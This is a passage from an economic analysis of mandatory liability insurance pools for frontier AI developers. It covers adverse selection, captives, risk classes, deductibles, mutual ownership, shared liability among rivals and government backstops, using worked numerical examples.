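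The clubs also stop members from avoiding a bill by leaving. A club may need several years to settle a year's claims, and if its money runs short, it can ask everyone who was a member that year to pay more. Several clubs did this after the 2008 financial crisis reduced the value of their investments. An owner that leaves must either guarantee that it will pay any such demand or pay a "release call", a percentage of its premium for each year that is still open, to end its obligations. An owner that had paid $1 million a year, with three years open at rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent, would pay a release call of $300,000.

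If a club sets its release call too low, departing members leave part of their losses to those who stay, as the Kansas banks did. A safe owner who cannot afford to move because the call is too high can be overcharged by the club. It is hard to tell how much the clubs have improved safety, because nearly all large ships belong to one.

### Selection, exit and care

| Scheme | Did the price follow a member's own risk? | How could a member leave? | Effect on care |
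|---|---|---|---|
| State bank funds | Hardly | Withdraw, change charter or switch schemes | Harmful in Kansas |
| Michigan fuel tanks after 1995 | Yes | Close the tanks | Leaks fell by over 20% |
| Texas oil and gas wells after 2001 | Partly, along with its wealth | Stop producing | Small firms' records improved |
| US reactors | Yes for insurance, no for assessments | Shut down the reactor | Unclear |
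| Ships | Yes, through its claims record | Change clubs and settle open years | Unclear |

The banks provide the best evidence of adverse selection, because they could choose whether to join or which kind of cover to buy. But their departures look different from the unravelling in the insurance models, in which members leave to avoid subsidising riskier members' future losses. In Kansas, Washington and Texas, most members left within a year or two, after heavy losses had already happened. They left to avoid paying for those losses, and banks in a pool where every member was equally safe would have had the same reason to leave.

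A pool that charged every developer a premium that perfectly matched its risk could therefore still collapse after one large claim, if members could leave without paying their share. The clubs' exit charges address this problem. Reactor owners face the strictest limits on leaving, because they can avoid future assessments only if they stop operating.

The evidence that mandates increase care is strongest where each owner had to bear close to its own costs. Part of the improvement came from the worst risks leaving the business, as owners in Michigan closed old tanks and small producers in Texas pumped less oil. An AI mandate that worked equally well might therefore lead a risky developer to withdraw a model or stop training new ones, and critics would probably say it was driving companies out of the market.

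The two successful cases also had thousands of tanks and wells and frequent accidents, so insurers could learn which tanks and wells were dangerous. Reactor operators had few serious accidents and relied on inspections by people who understood the work. A pool of AI developers would be in a similar position to the reactor operators, but with about a twentieth as many members as there are reactors and much less agreement about what makes a developer well run.

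## Who would join an AI pool, who would leave, and how?

AI developers would probably have easier ways out of a pool than reactor owners do, even if the law required them to insure. A mandate would stop them from going without cover, but they might still insure themselves, train models too small to fall under the law, move abroad, buy as little cover as possible, stop building the larger models or lobby for an exemption. Trout argued in 2024 that a mandate eliminates adverse selection, but the problem would return if safer developers used these routes more than riskier ones did.

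### Why a risky developer might refuse a discount

In the pool of A, B and C, C pays $30 million for cover with a fair price of $60 million, and A and B pay the rest. C may still want to leave if it couldn't pay a $2 billion claim itself. If it has only $500 million in assets, a claim would bankrupt it and cost it $500 million, and its victims would go without the rest. At a 3 percent yearly chance of a claim, C's expected cost without insurance is $15 million, half the uniform premium, so it would leave if it could. It would want to stay only if it had at least $1 billion to lose.

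The standard analysis of this behaviour is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 acts as if the most they could owe were $30,000. If they bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for damages they would never have paid themselves. A risk-neutral person in this position buys no insurance, even at a fair price. A risk-averse person buys none below a critical level of assets and full cover above it. With the square-root utility used earlier, that level is L/(2 − p) for a loss L with probability p, which is just over half of L when p is small.

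Such people also do too much of the risky activity and take too little care. A $10 million precaution that cut C's yearly chance of a claim from 3 to 2 percent would prevent $20 million of expected harm, but an uninsured C would reject it because it would save C only $5 million. If the law made C buy full cover and the premium depended on its care, C would save the whole $20 million. If the premium did not depend on its care, C would save nothing, and Shavell showed that compulsory insurance could then make it less careful than if it were uninsured.

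Under a uniform premium, C's gain falls between these cases, provided the pool notices the improvement and lowers its price. C would get a third of the saving in a pool of three, or $6.7 million, slightly more than it would save uninsured. In a pool of five it would get only $4 million.

The model includes only C's current assets, but C's owners may have much more to lose. Trout reports that in mid-2025 the French developer Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion. Most of the value of such a start-up lies in its algorithms, brand and staff, which victims could not easily turn into money. If C's owners stood to lose a $6 billion company, going uninsured would cost them $180 million a year, so they would willingly pay the pool $30 million. But the policy would be worth that to them only if it were large enough to save the company. C would still go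 bankrupt if it had $2 billion of cover and faced a $20 billion claim.

So the safest developer, A, may want to leave because it overpays, and the riskiest, C, because it has little to lose. With the reserve costs used earlier, if A leaves first, B and C follow, but if C leaves first, the premium falls to $15 million and A and B stay.

A might still have to pay for C's accidents after C left. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay, much as US insurers cover the debts of insolvent rivals through associations. C's expected shortfall is $45 million a year. If A and B split it, each would pay $22.5 million plus a $15 million premium, for a total of $37.5 million, compared with $30 million if C were in the pool. Under that rule, A would want the law to force C to insure.

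### Captives and proof of assets

The easiest way for a developer to avoid a mandate may be to show that it can pay claims itself. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) found that most of the compulsory insurance statutes examined let people count their own assets toward the required amount. In the paper's model, those with enough assets buy no insurance, and the rest buy only enough to cover the shortfall. If an AI law required $2 billion under the same rule, a developer with $100 billion in assets would buy nothing, while C would have to buy about $1.5 billion of cover. The pool would consist of poorly funded developers, whether or not they were safe.

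A captive has much the same effect. Large companies often use captives to meet insurance mandates, such as those for injured workers, because a captive costs less to run than outside cover and has to disclose less. Trout expects the largest AI companies, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, to insure themselves this way if the law allows it. Smaller companies are also interested in covering their own losses. According to Dey (2025), the Financial Times report on OpenAI's plans said that Anthropic was also exploring using investors' funds to settle lawsuits.

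High prices could drive out large developers, whether safe or risky. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that they would charge roughly 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, and would probably not sell cover much above $500 million. Even at 6 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year, twice the fair premium of the riskiest developer in the example. Any developer that could use a captive instead would then do so, so its departure would not indicate how safe it was.

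Trout would bar pure captives and would not let developers hold a minimum level of assets instead. A developer that insures itself may remain overconfident, and it still has reasons to race its rivals and neglect safety research that would benefit them too. A captive also has less reason than a commercial insurer to protect its credit rating, since it has no other customers to lose. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

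On the other side, a captive ends the cross-subsidy and keeps the developer's own money at risk. According to Shavell's 2005 paper, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, because premiums then reward precautions. When insurers can't observe care, insured parties take less of it, and requiring assets may be better. The case for barring captives therefore depends on the pool being able to judge developers' safety, or at least to insist on precautions. Trout notes that cyber insurers do the latter with multi-factor authentication.

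Developers might also raise the money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up cash as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the cash if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. The article suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover. If a mandate accepted bonds in place of pool membership, a developer that investors considered safe could pay them less than the pool's premium and leave. Bonds seem to have attracted the stronger banks in Texas in a similar way.

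### Staying outside the law

Most proposals, including Trout's, cover only the largest developers, so a company can avoid the requirements by being small. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes but would not require them to insure. It covers companies that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists start-ups among those who would not be liable, but the bill has no exemption for them, so a start-up that met both conditions would be liable too.

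A fixed computing threshold covers less over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and a developer could then build an equally capable model without being covered. Companies behind the frontier could avoid coverage this way most easily, whether or not they were careful. Legislators may also want to spare these companies. One aim of SB 3261, a reporting bill before the Illinois General Assembly, is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

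The model bill groups companies under the same management, so a developer could not escape it by splitting into small ones. But the bill exempts passive investors, so a rich parent company could fund a separately managed laboratory with few assets, and victims could not reach the parent's money under the bill. Shavell notes that people can shield assets from liability, so some developers may be judgment-proof by choice.

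Moving abroad would help less. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies wherever the developer has its headquarters, if the harm reaches a state's residents or people can use the model in that state. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent. An insurance mandate can work across borders, as it does in shipping. According to CSIS, a tanker needs liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. Similarly, a developer that sells mainly to American customers would lose them if it refused to insure. US law is much harder to enforce against a foreign developer with no American assets or sales, even if Americans can download its models.

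### Buying less, stopping or lobbying

Developers that stay in the pool can still buy only the minimum cover. Suppose the law requires $2 billion and the pool offers another $2 billion at the same uniform price. A low-risk developer has as little reason to buy the extra cover as it would have to join a voluntary pool, so adverse selection reappears above the minimum. Developers with little money would not buy the extra cover either, because it would pay for damages they could otherwise avoid paying. The most likely buyers are therefore developers that are both rich and risky.

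Developers could also nominally comply by buying a cheap policy that excludes the worst accidents, or one from an insurer too weak to pay claims. Trout would require policies of $2 billion or more from highly rated insurers, and would prohibit exclusions for damage to critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Weil would have the government set the minimum coverage according to the developer's circumstances.

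Some developers might stop building frontier models. Weil welcomes this when a company cannot afford the premium for its activities, but the argument depends on the premium being accurate. Suppose C earns $40 million a year before accident costs and causes $60 million of expected harm. It would stop if charged its fair premium of $60 million, but it still makes a profit if charged the uniform $30 million. A small developer as safe as A that earned $25 million would have to stop under the uniform premium, although its expected harm is only $10 million.

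Companies can sometimes borrow against future profits to pay the premium, as Shavell notes, so a lack of cash alone need not force them out. Whether the law should exclude judgment-proof developers depends partly on what they can control. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for people who can change the size of an accident instead of its probability. They found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity completely could be the best policy. AI developers can influence both the probability of an accident, for example by testing a model before release, and its size, for example by limiting how many people can use the model at first.

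If no insurer will sell the required cover, even safe and profitable developers have to stop. Trout would try to prevent this by encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening to make insurers form a joint underwriting association if the developers did not.

Lobbying can remove the liability that developers would have to insure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could keep this protection. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that a group of companies including OpenAI and Microsoft spent $50 million on federal lobbying between January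 and September 2025. With $20 billion of mandatory cover, developer A alone would overpay by $200 million a year, so it could justify spending a lot to change the law.

Because insurers would pay the claims, they too may want to limit developers' liability. Trout cites a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of the insurance lobby's influence.

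### Selection by size and by safety

Developers that leave the pool because they are large are not necessarily safer than those that stay. The AI Safety Index graded Google DeepMind C and Meta D+, although both have enormous assets behind them. Four hypothetical developers illustrate how much it matters whether developers leave because of their size or their safety. Each needs $2 billion of cover. A reserve costs the large ones $16 million a year, and the small ones keep no reserve.

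| Developer | Yearly chance of a claim | Assets | Fair premium | Yearly cost without cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and safer | 0.5% | $100 billion | $10 million | $26 million |
| Large and riskier | 3% | $100 billion | $60 million | $76 million |
| Small and safer | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Small and riskier | 3% | $0.5 billion | $60 million | $15 million |

If all four developers have to join, the uniform premium is $35 million. Only the large, riskier developer gains from the pool, and the other three would rather leave.

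Now suppose the law allows captives. Adverse selection then occurs despite the mandate. The large, safer developer leaves, and the premium for the others rises to $43.3 million. The large, riskier developer could also leave but stays because the pool is still cheaper.

If the pool's price includes a large markup, both large developers leave. The remaining two have the same average risk as before, so their expected claims still average $35 million. The same is true if the law exempts small developers and both of them leave. Selection by size therefore raises expected claims per member only if the departing developers are safer than average. But it does leave fewer members to share the cost of the pool's reserve.

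### What each kind of developer would probably do

These predictions are inferences from the models and from how members left other pools, and some would be hard to test with so few developers.

A large, safer developer would probably use a captive insurer if the law allowed one. If not, it would buy the minimum cover and press for risk-rated premiums. This prediction would be wrong if such a developer kept buying optional cover from the pool after an outside insurer offered it the same cover for less. It might do so if membership helped it win customers or if it valued the pool's inspections.

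The large, riskier developer is the pool's most willing member, provided the premium stays below its own expected cost. It would probably also buy more than the minimum cover. This prediction would be wrong if the developer set up a captive insurer even though every outside quote was well above the pool's price. It might do so because it underestimated its own risk or wanted to avoid inspection.

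If the premium were high, small, safer developers would probably stay below the computing threshold or stop building frontier models, because they cannot easily insure themselves. A cluster of training runs just below the threshold would support this prediction. The prediction would be wrong if small developers with good safety records kept crossing the threshold at the same rate as before the mandate. Many developers that avoided the pool would still buy ordinary insurance because, as Trout notes, business customers practically require general liability and cyber policies.

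A small, riskier developer would avoid the pool if it could, despite the subsidy, and would buy only the minimum cover if it had to join. If thinly funded developers with poor safety records voluntarily bought extra catastrophic cover, that would be evidence against this prediction. A start-up whose owners expect large future profits is an exception, because they may pay to protect the company even if it has few assets today.

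Developers that publish their models' weights cannot recall a model after others have copied it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions of the model. If a release added a 1 percent chance each year of a $2 billion claim, its fair premium would be $20 million a year, or $100 million over the five years. The developer would owe this even if it stopped building models, and it may earn little from a model it gives away.

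If publishing weights triggered a new assessment, as Weil proposes, covered developers would probably publish the weights of fewer of their most capable models, and more open releases would come from companies below the threshold or beyond the law's reach. This prediction would be wrong if covered developers kept publishing frontier weights at the same rate after their premiums rose. A decline would be less likely under a uniform premium, because the other members would pay most of the cost of each release.

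## Which pool rules would shrink the cross-subsidy, and at what cost?

In the pool of A, B and C, each developer pays $30 million a year for $2 billion of cover, and A overpays by $20 million. A mandate keeps A in the pool but doesn't reduce the overpayment. The pool's rules could reduce it by charging risky members more, covering less of each loss or keeping risky members out. Other rules pass the largest losses to rivals or taxpayers, who then pay for C's risk.

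### Risk classes

Suppose the pool puts A and B in one class and C in another, and charges each developer the average expected claims of its class. A and B then each pay $15 million, and C pays $60 million. A's loading falls from $20 million to $5 million, and the pool doesn't need to tell A from B.

The pool may put the wrong developer in the expensive class. Suppose it knows that one of the three is much riskier, but picks the right one only 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. A then has a 90 percent chance of paying $15 million and a 10 percent chance of paying $60 million, an average of $19.5 million. Any method better than a random guess makes A's average premium lower than the uniform premium. But if the pool does pick A, A pays six times its fair premium while C pays a quarter of its own. The mistake could last for years, because even a long run without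 claims is weak evidence of a developer's risk.

C can also cause the mistake deliberately. Moving to the cheaper class would save it $45 million a year, so it could spend nearly that much on looking safe. Some of the money might buy real safety, but training a model to pass the pool's tests may be cheaper. If C succeeds, the pool collects $45 million a year against expected claims of $90 million. Once the members split the shortfall equally, A again pays $30 million.

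More detailed pricing is not necessarily better. Xu and colleagues prove that extra information improves prices to the extent that it explains differences in expected losses, but the improvement they can guarantee shrinks as a formula uses more features and grows with the number of past cases. A pool with six developers has very few past cases, so a formula with a dozen factors could easily price those developers worse than two broad classes would.

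Someone also has to assign the classes. Weil cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund to rate cars, as a model and argues that insurers keep its ratings honest because they pay the claims. This works less well if the insurer is a mutual, because A and B would each save $15 million a year by keeping C in the expensive class, even if C had become as safe as they are on average. The rater should therefore be independent of the members too.

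The pool could also let members sort themselves by risk, by offering a lower premium to developers that accept closer inspection. Trout cites a US study of drivers who could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became 30 percent safer still once monitored. However, C would also accept inspection if it expected to fool the inspectors.

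Even perfect classes would measure liability rather than harm. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, warns that mandatory insurance stops tracking risk where companies escape liability for the harm they cause. If a new legal protection blocked half of the claims against C, C's fair premium would fall to $30 million without its models becoming safer.

### Deductibles

If each developer pays the first $500 million of a claim, the pool covers only $1.5 billion, and the cross-subsidy shrinks in proportion.

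| | Full cover | $500 million deductible | Deductible and two risk classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's premium | $30 million | $22.5 million | $11.25 million |
| A's loading | $20 million | $15 million | $3.75 million |
| C's premium | $30 million | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| C's discount | $30 million | $22.5 million | None |

A gains less than the table suggests. Its premium falls by $7.5 million, but it now expects to pay $2.5 million a year in claims itself, so it is $5 million better off before counting the cost of keeping $500 million ready. If that costs 0.8 percent a year, or $4 million, A gains $1 million. If it costs 1 percent, A gains nothing. A would also be indifferent to leaving the pool altogether at 1 percent, because a deductible is in effect a partial departure.

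According to Trout, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make a similar point when they describe deductibles as the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on care. In the earlier pool of five, a member bought a safety measure it otherwise refused once it bore more than a sixth of its own losses. With a $500 million deductible, it would bear a quarter of a $2 billion claim, which is above that threshold.

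All of this assumes that members can pay the deductible. Suppose C has only $100 million when a claim arrives. If the pool pays only its own share, C's victims are $400 million short. If the pool promises to pay victims in full, it must cover that $400 million, which adds $12 million a year to its expected costs. The uniform premium becomes $26.5 million, and A's loading is $19 million, barely less than with no deductible.

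The pool could make each member set aside the $500 million as collateral, but a small, careful developer might not be able to raise that much. Even a rich developer could face other demands on its cash after a serious accident. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

A fixed deductible also removes a smaller share of the loading as cover grows. With $20 billion of cover, a $500 million deductible would cut A's loading only from $200 million to $195 million.

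### Inspection and expulsion

A pool that cannot price risk accurately can still refuse to insure members that skip basic precautions. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Trout and colleagues report that smaller AI companies already face conditions like this, because business customers want them to carry insurance and insurers want certain safeguards first.

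Suppose inspecting all three developers costs $15 million a year and reduces C's chance of a claim from 3 to 2 percent. Each developer's premium, including its share of the inspection cost, falls from $30 million to about $28.3 million. A saves a little even though it helps pay for inspections it may not need. If the inspections cut C's risk by less than 0.75 percentage points, they cost more than they save the pool.

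A pool that insures the whole industry would have reason to bring careless members up to the existing safety standard but less reason to raise that standard. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. Trout points out that a better safety method could then make every member that had not adopted it easier to sue. Strict liability avoids this problem, because a developer has to pay whether or not it followed common practice.

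Expulsion is much more serious under a mandate, because a developer that can't buy cover elsewhere has to shut down, whereas in a voluntary market it could carry on uninsured. A and B could cut their premiums to $15 million each by expelling C, but they would pay the same amount if the pool kept C and used two risk classes. If C earned $100 million a year before accident costs, it could have paid its fair premium of $60 million and still made a profit.

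A right of appeal to a regulator would limit this power. The law could also require the pool to accept every developer, but the law would probably have to cap premiums too, so that the pool couldn't drive a developer out by quoting an absurdly high one. A cap brings some of the subsidy back. Under a $45 million cap, C pays $15 million less than its expected claims. A and B share that shortfall equally and pay $22.5 million each, so A's loading rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

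Models that C has already released can still cause harm after the pool expels it. An occurrence policy covers incidents that happen while the policy is in force, even if the victims sue years later. A claims-made policy covers only claims made during its term, so C's victims could lose their cover on the day of the expulsion. Neither policy would automatically cover a later accident involving an old model. To protect these victims, the pool would have to keep covering models that C released as a member, and A and B would keep paying for part of the losses from those models.

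### What mutual ownership changes

A mutual can pay its members a dividend after a good year and charge them a supplementary call, or extra bill, after a bad one. Insurance economists call such a policy participating. *Adverse Selection, Aggregate Uncertainty, and the Role for Mutual Insurance Contracts* (Smith and Stutzer, 1990) adds a risk that insurers cannot diversify away to the Rothschild and Stiglitz model. It finds that low-risk customers reveal themselves by choosing participating policies, while others buy policies with fixed terms.

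An invented example illustrates how sharing a common risk can reveal a member's own risk. Suppose that one year in ten is bad because a new kind of attack on AI models appears. A is well protected, so its chance of a claim is 0.5 percent every year. C's chance is 1 percent in ordinary years and 21 percent in bad ones, which still averages 3 percent. If a policy pays $500 million less per claim in bad years, A loses an average of $0.25 million a year and C loses $10.5 million, or 42 times as much. The same cut in ordinary years would cost C only twice as much as A. An insurer can therefore make a policy unattractive to C at little cost to A by putting the worst terms in the bad years.

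This signal fails if C is judgment-proof, because a developer with few assets can readily promise to share deficits that it won't be able to pay. Reducing payments in bad years would also leave victims with less money when accidents were most common, unless the developers made up the difference.

Restricting cover can also sort people by risk. Xiang Hu Bao was a huge Chinese online scheme whose participants directly shared the cost of one another's critical illnesses. It offered less cover to older people, and *Mutual Risk Sharing and Fintech* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that low-risk people may therefore have joined the scheme while high-risk people bought ordinary insurance. There are too few AI developers to split up this way without losing most of the benefit of pooling.

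Mutuals can also sustain a cross-subsidy. *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle* (Picard, 2009) proves that an equilibrium always exists when insurers in the Rothschild and Stiglitz model can offer participating policies. That equilibrium is the subsidised pair of policies that Miyazaki and Spence described.

In the earlier market with 5 percent high-risk buyers, a rival broke up the full-cover pool by attracting the low-risk buyers with a deductible policy. If the original insurer is a mutual, the high-risk buyers left behind face a supplementary call that raises their cost from 13.76 to 32. They would therefore follow the low-risk buyers to the rival's policy and make it unprofitable, so the rival has no reason to offer it. Picard's model doesn't need Wilson's assumption that insurers anticipate their rivals' withdrawals, because the supplementary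 call in the mutual's contract deters the rival.

The theory predicts that mutuals will form where a cross-subsidy is useful, and they would help to preserve A's overpayment. Picard shows in *Equilibrium in insurance markets with adverse selection when insurers pay policy dividends* that investor-owned insurers charging actuarially fair prices can coexist with mutuals that cross-subsidise. In these models, however, the subsidy survives only if low-risk customers get better cover in return. Under a mandate with a uniform premium, A has to pay the subsidy even if it gets nothing in return.

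Picard also assumes a very large number of customers with independent risks, so the mutual never has to call on members for more money. An AI mutual could not count on that. If one of the three developers had a $2 billion claim in the first year, the claim would use up the $90 million in premiums, and each member would owe about $637 million more.

### A mutual or a joint underwriting association?

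Trout calls a mutual the carrot and a joint underwriting association the stick. Developers that formed a mutual would pay lower premiums, since it would return any surplus to them. It could also borrow engineers from them, as nuclear operators do, and would have more reason to invest in safety research that all its members could use. Trout expects an association to charge more and do less to prevent accidents.

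*A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard* (Smith and Stutzer, 1995) gives some historical support for this view. Its evidence from the insurance industry suggests that mutuals arose as an efficient response to moral hazard and to risks that affect all members at once. Dattani and co-authors add that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual's members would have the expertise to investigate and a financial reason to do so.

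But they would also be competitors with a legitimate reason to meet, set common rules and discuss one another's plans. They could also use the premium to raise prices. Suppose five developers expect losses of 2 cents per use of their models, but their mutual charges 3 cents and returns the surplus in equal shares. Each developer gets back only 0.2 cents of the extra cent it pays per use, so its cost per use rises by 0.8 cents. All five then have a reason to charge customers more, and they recover the extra premiums as dividends. Returning the surplus in proportion to use would prevent this.

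Members might also vote against admitting new competitors, because under a mandate with a single insurer, a developer refused membership would be kept out of the market. If a developer as safe as B joined A, B and C, the uniform premium would fall from $30 million to $27.5 million. But a member that expected to lose $50 million a year in profits to the newcomer would give up the $2.5 million saving to keep it out.

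A joint underwriting association would be less open to both abuses because developers would not own it. A mutual could reduce the abuses by publishing its standards, admitting any developer that met them, and letting developers appeal to a regulator. It would then have to insure some developers that its members distrusted, but otherwise incumbents could decide which of their rivals could operate. It would therefore make little sense to grant the mutual a monopoly without these limits.

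### Making rivals pay

Even a well-run pool can run out of money. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the joint liability mentioned earlier, which would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from inputs such as computing power, parameter counts and AI revenue.

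Suppose C causes $20 billion of damage. The pool pays $2 billion and C pays its last $500 million, which leaves $17.5 billion for A and B to cover. B is twice as risky as A, so if they split it by actual risk, A would owe about $5.8 billion and B about $11.7 billion. But Friedman's inputs mostly measure size. If the formula used only revenue and A earned nine times as much as B, A would owe $15.75 billion despite being the safest of the three.

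The proposal gives rivals a strong reason to watch one another. If C has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing this accident, halving that chance saves C only $250,000 a year, because C can lose no more than $500 million. The same reduction saves A about $2.9 million a year under the split by risk, nearly 12 times as much. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and by sharing tools that detect or constrain dangerous behaviour in AI models. Such tools cost little to copy, so A might give them to C for free.

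A would still have no right to inspect C's laboratories unless C agreed or the law required it. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption could also protect the kind of collusion that makes a mutual risky.

A safe, rich developer like A would gain little from the scheme. It can pay for most of its own accidents, so it would rarely need its rivals' money, but it would expect to pay about $5.8 million a year towards C's accidents. The payments at least go to victims, and C's owners lose their company before A pays anything. Friedman compares this loss to a deductible that takes everything the developer has, which limits moral hazard.

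Friedman would consider exceptions, for example if the failing company were close to a safety breakthrough or a foreign competitor might buy its assets. Rivals' payments could then be loans to the company. Without repayment, A would be rescuing a competitor as well as compensating its victims.

### A public layer above the pool

Some losses would be too large for the whole industry to cover, and adding members may not help. Suppose a shared failure occurs one year in 100 and raises the average loss per developer from $20 million to $1 billion. Xu and colleagues' formula for such failures gives the average loss a standard deviation of about $98 million, even with an unlimited number of members. They conclude that private insurance for AI agents needs limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for these losses.

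Stetler and Trout and colleagues both suggest government backstops for catastrophic AI risk. Who subsidises whom then depends on what the government charges.

Suppose the pool covers the first $2 billion of a loss and the government covers the next $18 billion. One claim in ten uses up both layers, and the others stay within the first. The yearly chance of a $20 billion loss is therefore 0.05 percent for A, 0.1 percent for B and 0.3 percent for C. A fair price for the public layer is $9 million for A, $18 million for B and $54 million for C. The table shows how much each gains or loses on average, assuming that developers would otherwise have to pay for the losses themselves.

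| Yearly price of the public layer | A | B | C | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | +$9 million | +$18 million | +$54 million | −$81 million |
| $10 million each | −$1 million | +$8 million | +$44 million | −$51 million |
| $27 million each | −$18 million | −$9 million | +$27 million | $0 |
| Each developer's fair price | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A free government layer removes A's complaint by making taxpayers pay, and two-thirds of their money supports C, the riskiest developer. If the government charges a flat fee of $10 million, taxpayers lose $51 million a year and A pays slightly more than its cover is worth. A fee of $27 million lets the government break even, but A is then subsidising C again. If C could never have paid for a $20 billion loss, much of the gain the table shows for C goes to its victims instead, but the cost to taxpayers is the same.

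A free or flat-priced layer also weakens the reward for safety. If C reduced its chance of a $20 billion accident from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, it would save the government $18 million a year and keep none of it. Trout gives the example of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is funded mainly by a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout expects national compensation funds like this to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

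The government could charge risk-rated prices, but it would have the same trouble as the pool in telling A from C. Leung and colleagues suggest asking which obstacle to insurance each proposed arrangement removes. Public money removes the limit on how large a loss the insurer can pay, but it does not make the loss easier to predict. Two broad classes might again be the best available compromise. If the government put C in the right class, A and B would each pay $13.5 million for the public layer and C would pay $54 million. A's price would include a loading of $4.5 million, and taxpayers would have no expected loss.
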